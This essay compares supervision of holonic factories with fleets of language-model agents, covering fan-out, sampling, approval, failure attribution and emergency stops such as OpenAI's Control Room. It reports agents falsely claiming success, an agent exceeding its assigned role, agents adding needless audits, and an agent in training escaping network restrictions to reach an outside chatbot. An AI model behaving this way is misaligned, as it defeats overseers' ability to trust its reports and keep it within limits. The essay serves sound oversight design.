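A machine agent can repeat steps or stop too early if its program has a bug, but it can't reinterpret its role, as GPT-4o-mini did in Vyas and colleagues' mixing plant. The planning agent had already chosen a response to a weakened pump, and the other agent only had to switch on the equipment for it. Instead, that agent reconsidered the fault and switched on the main pump as well. All its errors consisted of switching on extra equipment, so a stricter list of permitted equipment for each plan would have prevented them.

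False reports of success are more serious for a fleet than for a single agent, because other agents build on them. PROSA assumes that a machine's holon mirrors the state of the real machine, but a language-model worker's report can be false. Cursor's agents sometimes said they had finished when they hadn't. A planner that accepts such a report will assign tasks that depend on the unfinished work.

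Köhle and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which agents had to notice false reports from the equipment. The agents could discover the idle assembly module because a separate module inspected the plates. False reports from agents can be handled the same way, with evidence that a task is complete coming from something other than the agent that did it, such as a test or an inspection. Contract nets and shared task lists therefore need more checking with language models than they did with machine agents.

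### Finding the cause of a failure

When a mill stops, engineers can usually learn from its controller which machine failed and when. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in a fleet of language-model agents, a small error can pass through several agents, making its origin hard to trace. For example, when Muku's agents mixed up dollars and cents, the mistake showed only in the final total.

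Researchers have begun to test whether software can trace such failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest wrong action that contributed to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores methods separately on finding the right agent and finding the right step. A method that always identified the planner as the source could get a good agent score without helping an engineer much.

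A failure can also have more than one reasonable explanation. In Muku's test, a clearer plan, a question from either agent or a careful review could each have prevented the mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects judgements from several experts, and questions the reliability of earlier software-generated labels. A fleet needs detailed records at least as much as a factory does, but diagnosing a failure from them is harder.

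### Copying, restarting and undoing

A factory has to buy any spare mill it keeps, and DaimlerChrysler found that such flexibility often wasn't worth the cost. The operator of an agent fleet can start another agent in seconds and pay for it only while it runs, which weakens the economic objection to spare capacity. Software can also stop an agent and release its lock, which removes one cause of deadlock.

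A fleet can also give one task to several copies of an agent and keep the result that passes the tests. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 94% of the time. If the copies all fail on the same tasks, the success rate stays at 60%. Vyas and colleagues saw failures persist across attempts when the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4o-mini could revise a failed plan up to five times, but its revisions rescued none of the runs that needed correction. If each revision had an independent 50% chance of success, five would have rescued 97% of those runs.

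Restarting an agent clears its context window, which helps if the agent is confused but also erases what it has learned. Köhle and colleagues reduced this loss by keeping the factory's state in a separate program and adding that state to every prompt. With this record, the single agent's success rate across all nine tasks rose from 88% to 93%. A replacement agent could start from the same record.

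Restarting the agents doesn't repeat their decisions, however. *Factory-simulator* (2026) ran a team of language-model agents twice in the same simulated business, with the same settings and no memory of earlier runs. The checks on materials and accounts found no errors, yet profits differed by about 211,571 units of the simulation's currency. The software could replay the recorded actions exactly but couldn't make the model produce them again. Engineers who want to reproduce a failure therefore need the full record of the run, and a single good run is weak evidence that a fleet is reliable.

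The largest advantage of software agents is that their work is easier to undo. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, an order that uses both assembly modules needs at least 20 tool calls, or 41 if the first attempt contains a defective block and the plate has to be recycled. An agent that edits its own copy of a repository can discard the copy. But undoing work gets harder once others have used the result. At Cursor's peak of 1,000 commits an hour, about 500 commits would follow an error that went unnoticed for 30 minutes, and some of them would depend on it.

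Some effects also outlast the agent that caused them. In the hiring simulations in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, one biased agent made others biased, and they stayed biased after the researchers removed the first agent. Emails and payments are also harder to reverse than changes to code, so they need a check beforehand.

### Work that software can check

A factory can measure a finished part with a gauge, without relying on the machine that made it. Compilers and tests provide a similar check for code, and proof checkers do so for mathematics. In these fields, a planner can give workers a lot of freedom over how they reach a result, because the check can catch errors the workers miss. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so agents can pass all of them and still deliver a poor program.

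Business advice, legal analysis and research plans have no such gauge, and fleets often use another language model as the judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by having models mark the answers of other models. A judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when it had made a mistake itself, so a fleet that relied on such a judge could reject its best work.

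More reviewers can also mean more false alarms. In *The More the Better?* (2026), teams and single agents looked for errors in a financial review task. Teams caught more of the well-hidden errors than single agents did with two of the four models tested, but raised more false alarms with three. Someone has to investigate those alarms, which uses up part of the time the fleet was meant to save.

Designers can sometimes make part of such work checkable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding answers in sources instead of looking for agreement between models. If a legal agent has to quote the article it relies on, software can confirm that the article exists and the quotation is accurate. Deciding whether the article applies to the case still requires judgement.

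## How people can supervise many agents

A person has to judge work whose quality no test can establish, and people have limited time. A standard estimate from robotics is that one supervisor can look after about 11 agents if each needs a three-minute check after every half hour of work. A fleet of 1,000 would need 91 supervisors. Fleet operators therefore try to decide as much as possible before a run starts and let planners handle most problems. People then concentrate on samples of the work, dangerous actions and emergency stops.

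### The "magic human"

Trentesaux and Millot (2016), in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"*, criticise designers of intelligent factories for ignoring the operator while the system works, then relying on them to fix whatever the automation can't. They call this imaginary operator the "magic human". UPHF, a university in Valenciennes with a research project on the problem, says this operator is assumed to observe, decide and act perfectly. Real operators often lack the information they need to decide well.

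Suppose the workshop runs on ADACOR, and its orders have moved to mill B after mill A's breakdown. At 12:30 the system alerts a supervisor because the rush order will miss its 15:00 deadline. The morning's schedule is out of date, so the supervisor has to find out which orders moved and why, when each will now finish, which customers can wait, and what else would change if the rush order went first. The supervisor can't learn any of this from a screen that shows only that mill A has stopped.

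Trentesaux and Millot want designers to define the operator's role early, based on what people can and can't do. Holonic designers generally preferred to commit late, but this decision is hard to postpone because a system can't show an operator the reasons for its decisions if it never recorded them. *Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems* adds that an operator and a self-organising system need "know-how-to-cooperate" as well as know-how about the process. This includes dividing tasks, communicating and understanding each other.

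Redirecting parts one at a time is too slow for an operator when dozens of them are choosing their own routes through a factory. *Cooperation models between humans and artificial self-organizing systems* proposes that people steer the factory by adjusting its parameters and incentives instead. For example, in a cell where machines attract parts with signals, an operator can weaken one machine's signal, making every part less likely to go there. One adjustment influences many decisions, but its overall effect is hard to predict.

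Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues (2021), in *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0*, gave supervisors of such a cell a program for simulating new signal strengths before applying them. The supervisors had to meet a production plan, limit energy use and deal with breakdowns. Output averaged 6.80 products under one way of organising the supervisors and 7.04 under the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

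Participants who performed better and used the simulation most tended to feel they hadn't had enough training. Those who rated their own cooperation with the system highest tended to underestimate how complex it was. A supervisor's confidence may therefore be a poor sign that they understand what the agents are doing.

### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can be left alone. The usual estimate is:

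agents per person = (time an agent can be left alone / time each check takes) + 1

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and a check takes three, it needs three minutes of attention in every 33. While the supervisor checks one agent, ten others can be working, so the fan-out is 11. With three-minute checks, the estimate gives:

| Time an agent can be left alone | Agents per person | Supervisors for 1,000 agents |
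|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.3 | 231 |
| 30 minutes | 11 | 91 |
| 8 hours | 161 | 7 |
| 50 hours | 1,001 | 1 |

The last row can also be calculated from the supervisor's time. Someone who never takes a break can handle 20 three-minute calls an hour. If 1,000 agents share those calls equally, each can call once every 50 hours. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours. One person on duty throughout could have taken about 1,760 calls, so fewer than one agent in five could have asked a question.

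Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots one person can control to activity time, which is how long a robot keeps working effectively before it needs a new instruction. Activity time can be much longer than anyone would want to leave a robot unchecked. A language-model agent might work for days without getting stuck, but if it can delete a customer's records, a supervisor may want to check on it more often.

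### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that agents need attention one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. Real calls arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly three minutes, the average waits are:

| Calls per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 6 minutes |
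| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A supervisor who has to answer quickly therefore needs some idle time. If the supervisor takes 16 calls an hour instead of 20, each of 1,000 agents can call about once every 63 hours instead of every 50.

Language-model agents can lengthen the queue because they often hit the same problem at the same time, as Carlini's 16 agents did when they tried to compile Linux. If 100 agents report one bug at once and the supervisor answers them separately, the last agent waits almost five hours. Software that groups matching reports could let the supervisor answer them all with one reply.

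Switching between problems also takes time. If a supervisor needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing before each three-minute check, the hourly limit falls from 20 calls to 12. Each of 1,000 agents can then call only once every 83 hours. Later versions of the formula include time spent waiting and switching. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that its new model is more accurate than earlier ones.

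The estimate is least reliable when an agent has a problem and doesn't report it. An agent that wrongly reports success doesn't ask for help, so it seems easy to supervise. If engineers use how rarely an agent asks for help to measure how long it can be left alone, an agent that never asks will score highest, however bad its work is. Supervisors therefore need ways to find problems that agents haven't reported.

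### How closely companies supervised agents in 2025

Most companies with agents in use avoided the problem by letting them do little before a person stepped in. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said that their agents ran at most ten before human intervention, and 47% said fewer than five. (The paper gives the first limit as "at most" ten in some places and "fewer than" ten in others.)

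If each step takes one minute and each check takes three minutes, one person can supervise about four agents that stop after every ten steps, which is a fan-out of about four. By contrast, Cursor's browser fleet made 10 million tool calls in a week, and Lin says it needed no intervention once it had started.

Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also used structured workflows, which fixed the order of the work. One agent dealing with medical insurance, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was necessary and then identified risks. It could decide how to do each step but could not change the order. Only one team allowed unrestricted exploration, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

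Pan and colleagues present their figures as evidence of how developers approach the problem, not as fixed estimates for the industry. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and models have improved a lot since the survey closed in October 2025. A limit of ten steps is a weak measure of supervision, because one step might look up a date and another might send a payment.

### Setting goals before the run

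Writing instructions takes a supervisor the same effort whether ten agents follow them or 1,000, but a mistake in them affects every agent that follows them. Lin told the browser fleet to implement the official web specifications, and agents spent time on features that few websites use. He had assumed that they would also keep the browser reasonably fast, but they didn't balance speed against other goals until he added explicit instructions and time limits.

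Lin found that firm limits worked better than reminders. For instance, banning partial implementations was more effective than telling agents to remember to finish. Agents asked for "many" tasks produced only a few, but they were more ambitious when given a range of 20 to 100. However, agents given detailed lists concentrated on the listed items and neglected the wider purpose.

No supervisor can foresee everything, so some instructions have to come from experience. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes agents for research on materials, divides human intervention into two parts:

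total intervention = one-time fixes + supervision of each run

One-time fixes become permanent rules. In a study of alloys, these rules included a safeguard against stopping other people's jobs on shared processors, and a check that reconstructs an atomic structure when a calculated energy looks suspicious. People supervise each run by setting the research goal, redirecting the work at important points and deciding when to stop.

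This is a useful way to measure progress. If a fleet needs 50 interventions in its first run and engineers turn 40 of them into working rules, the next similar run should need only ten. *MatHarness* predicts that the effort spent on one-time fixes per run will approach zero as runs accumulate. That is plausible for repeated work, but a fleet that keeps taking on new kinds of task will keep needing new fixes.

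Supervisors sometimes have to keep agents' own procedures from getting in the way of the goal. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a study of research on chip-design software, describes agents that treated another audit as a condition for continuing. In one project, four of 16 selected interventions cut back review or procedure. In another, people rejected restrictions that made a theorem easy to prove by abandoning the intended problem. But one of the researchers' technical suggestions brought no improvement, so they came to treat their own ideas as hypotheses for the agents to test.

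### Passing problems up the layers

Even when goals are settled in advance, workers still meet problems they can't solve. Suppose each of 1,000 workers meets one every five hours. That makes 200 an hour, ten times what a person can handle. If planners resolve 90% of them and a second layer of planners resolves 90% of the rest, only two an hour reach the human supervisor.

The planners need to know which problems to pass on to a person. A worker that can't find a file should ask its planner. A planner that has to choose between two customers' deadlines, as with the workshop's rush order, should ask a person if the answer depends on contracts that no agent has seen.

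*HERA* (2026) tests an agent that measures quantum devices under a strict escalation rule. The operator grants autonomy with an agreed phrase. The agent then goes through an equipment checklist, which includes confirming that the magnet is at zero field, and starts working alone only if every item passes. It can't change the safety limits, and a setting outside them causes an error before any hardware moves. If the agent has any concern about safety, it stops, notifies the operator and loses its autonomy until the operator grants it again.

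In ADACOR, by contrast, machines gain autonomy after a fault, because waiting for a supervisor would waste production time. In the quantum laboratory, waiting loses some measurement time, but a wrong action could ruin the device. A fleet can use both rules. A worker whose test fails can try another method, but one that finds it can reach a customer's live database should stop. *HERA*'s rule would be hard to apply to every doubt in a fleet of 1,000, because hundreds of stopped agents would soon be waiting for the operator's permission.

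### Sampling and audit

Escalation can't reveal errors that agents don't notice, so someone also has to inspect work that appears to be fine. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a language model score its confidence in each answer. Experts checked the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample matters because the model may be confident in a wrong answer, and experts would miss such errors if they checked only the answers with low scores.

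Sampling finds common errors much more easily than rare ones. If 1% of finished tasks have a hidden defect, a supervisor has to inspect 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect. At three minutes each, this takes about 15 hours. If the defect affects one task in 1,000, the supervisor has to inspect 2,995 tasks, which takes about 150 hours. These estimates assume that the supervisor recognises every defect, which is optimistic for a three-minute check.

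Random samples are good for measuring ordinary quality, but a supervisor shouldn't rely on them to catch a rare disaster. Inspecting more of the riskiest work helps, as long as some of the sample remains random.

An audit can also look for patterns across the whole fleet. Lin recorded every message, action and command output with a timestamp so he could replay sessions. Major problems tended to recur across many agents, which made them easier to find. Cursor's agents searched the logs and helped explain why behaviour didn't match the instructions. In one case, many agents were running the same Git command at once and interfering with each other, which wouldn't be obvious from any single agent's report.

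### Approving actions that nobody can undo

Supervisors can let agents do reversible work freely but require approval for actions that can't be undone, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, because a later audit doesn't help much. *HERA* has one list of operations that need the operator's consent and another of operations that are banned. Pan and colleagues found similar restrictions in companies. Some agents could read a live system but not change it, and others recommended an action that an engineer then carried out, as operators did at Rockwell's steel mill.

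Approval is practical only if requests are rare. If each of 1,000 agents asks once a day, about 42 requests arrive every hour, twice what one person can review at three minutes each. The supervisor can then either delay the work or approve requests without reading them properly. The second choice brings back the magic human, since the system depends on a careful decision that nobody has time to make.

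Each request also has to contain enough information for a decision. "Delete 4,000 files?" is hard to judge without knowing which files they are, why the agent proposed deleting them, whether a backup exists, and what will happen if the supervisor refuses. Software, rather than the agent, should collect as many of these facts as possible, because the agent may have misunderstood what the files are for.

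A person who approves actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and upload it, and each step could look normal on its own. A monitor that follows the whole session is more likely to detect this. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI replayed some situations in which a model had previously taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The test used only a small set of known cases, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

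False alarms take up supervisors' time too. If a monitor wrongly pauses each agent once every 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 produces ten false alarms an hour, enough to occupy half of one person's time.

### Stopping a fleet

A supervisor who finds a serious problem needs to stop the agents quickly. OpenAI had trouble doing this on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

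In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), a monitor sends the dangerous job's number to Control Room. When that job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

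The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. If Control Room had worked as described in September and staff had used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have stopped about 16 minutes after its first query. Twelve of those minutes would have passed before the alert, so faster detection would now save more time than stopping the agent faster.

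Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails, whereas a PROSA shop can keep running if its advisory staff holon fails. Both choices are reasonable, because a factory loses money whenever its scheduler's failure stops production, while a fleet may be dangerous to leave running without a working emergency stop. However, OpenAI has accepted the kind of bottleneck that factory researchers tried to avoid, because a fault in one central system can interrupt every job that depends on it.

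Stopping agents doesn't undo what they have done. At Cursor's peak rate, a fleet would add about ten commits in 35 seconds and 2,500 in two and a half hours. Stopping the fleet would also leave some changes unfinished. Supervisors therefore need a saved version of the work to return to. They should also be able to stop one branch of a fleet, because they may hesitate to stop one agent if doing so discards the work of 1,000.

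A company can use such a switch only on computers it controls. Stan notes that experts have doubts about shutting down large models, which may run in many data centres designed to survive the loss of any one. A business that rents a model can't switch off the provider's computers, but it can cut its own agents' access to tools and accounts.

### Do layers help supervisors or hide errors?

Layers of planners make a fleet's reports short enough for a supervisor to read. If 1,000 workers each write 200 words, a supervisor reading 250 words a minute needs more than 13 hours. If each planner combines 12 reports into one 200-word report, and a second layer of planners does the same with those reports, seven remain, which the supervisor can read in under six minutes.

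But each summary leaves things out. If each planner recognises and passes on 90% of the serious warnings it receives, 81% reach the supervisor after two layers and 73% after three, assuming the planners' mistakes are independent. If the planners all run on the same model, the second may pass on nearly everything that the first did, so the total loss could be closer to 10%. However, the same kinds of warning would then be lost every time, and adding another planner or repeating the run would recover few of them.

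The evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, independent agents omitted needed information more often than teams with an orchestrator did, so a layer that checks work can improve the information that reaches the top. But Cursor's overloaded executor announced that the project was complete when it wasn't, and a supervisor who read only its reports would have believed it. For Cursor's later design, Lin doesn't report how many of the workers' concerns reached the root planner, or how many the planner should have passed to a person.

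Layers therefore handle routine problems well, but a supervisor shouldn't rely on them alone to learn whether the fleet is working. The supervisor should receive some facts, such as test results, spending and attempts to use forbidden tools, without a planner summarising them. Random samples should come from the workers' original records, and a monitor outside the chain of planners should be able to alert a person directly.

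A supervisor has to fit these checks in alongside other work. In one hour, a supervisor might answer eight escalated problems, inspect five random tasks and review three requests for approval. At three minutes each, this takes 48 minutes and leaves 12 for emergencies. If 1,000 workers each finish one task an hour, the supervisor inspects 0.5% of their work.
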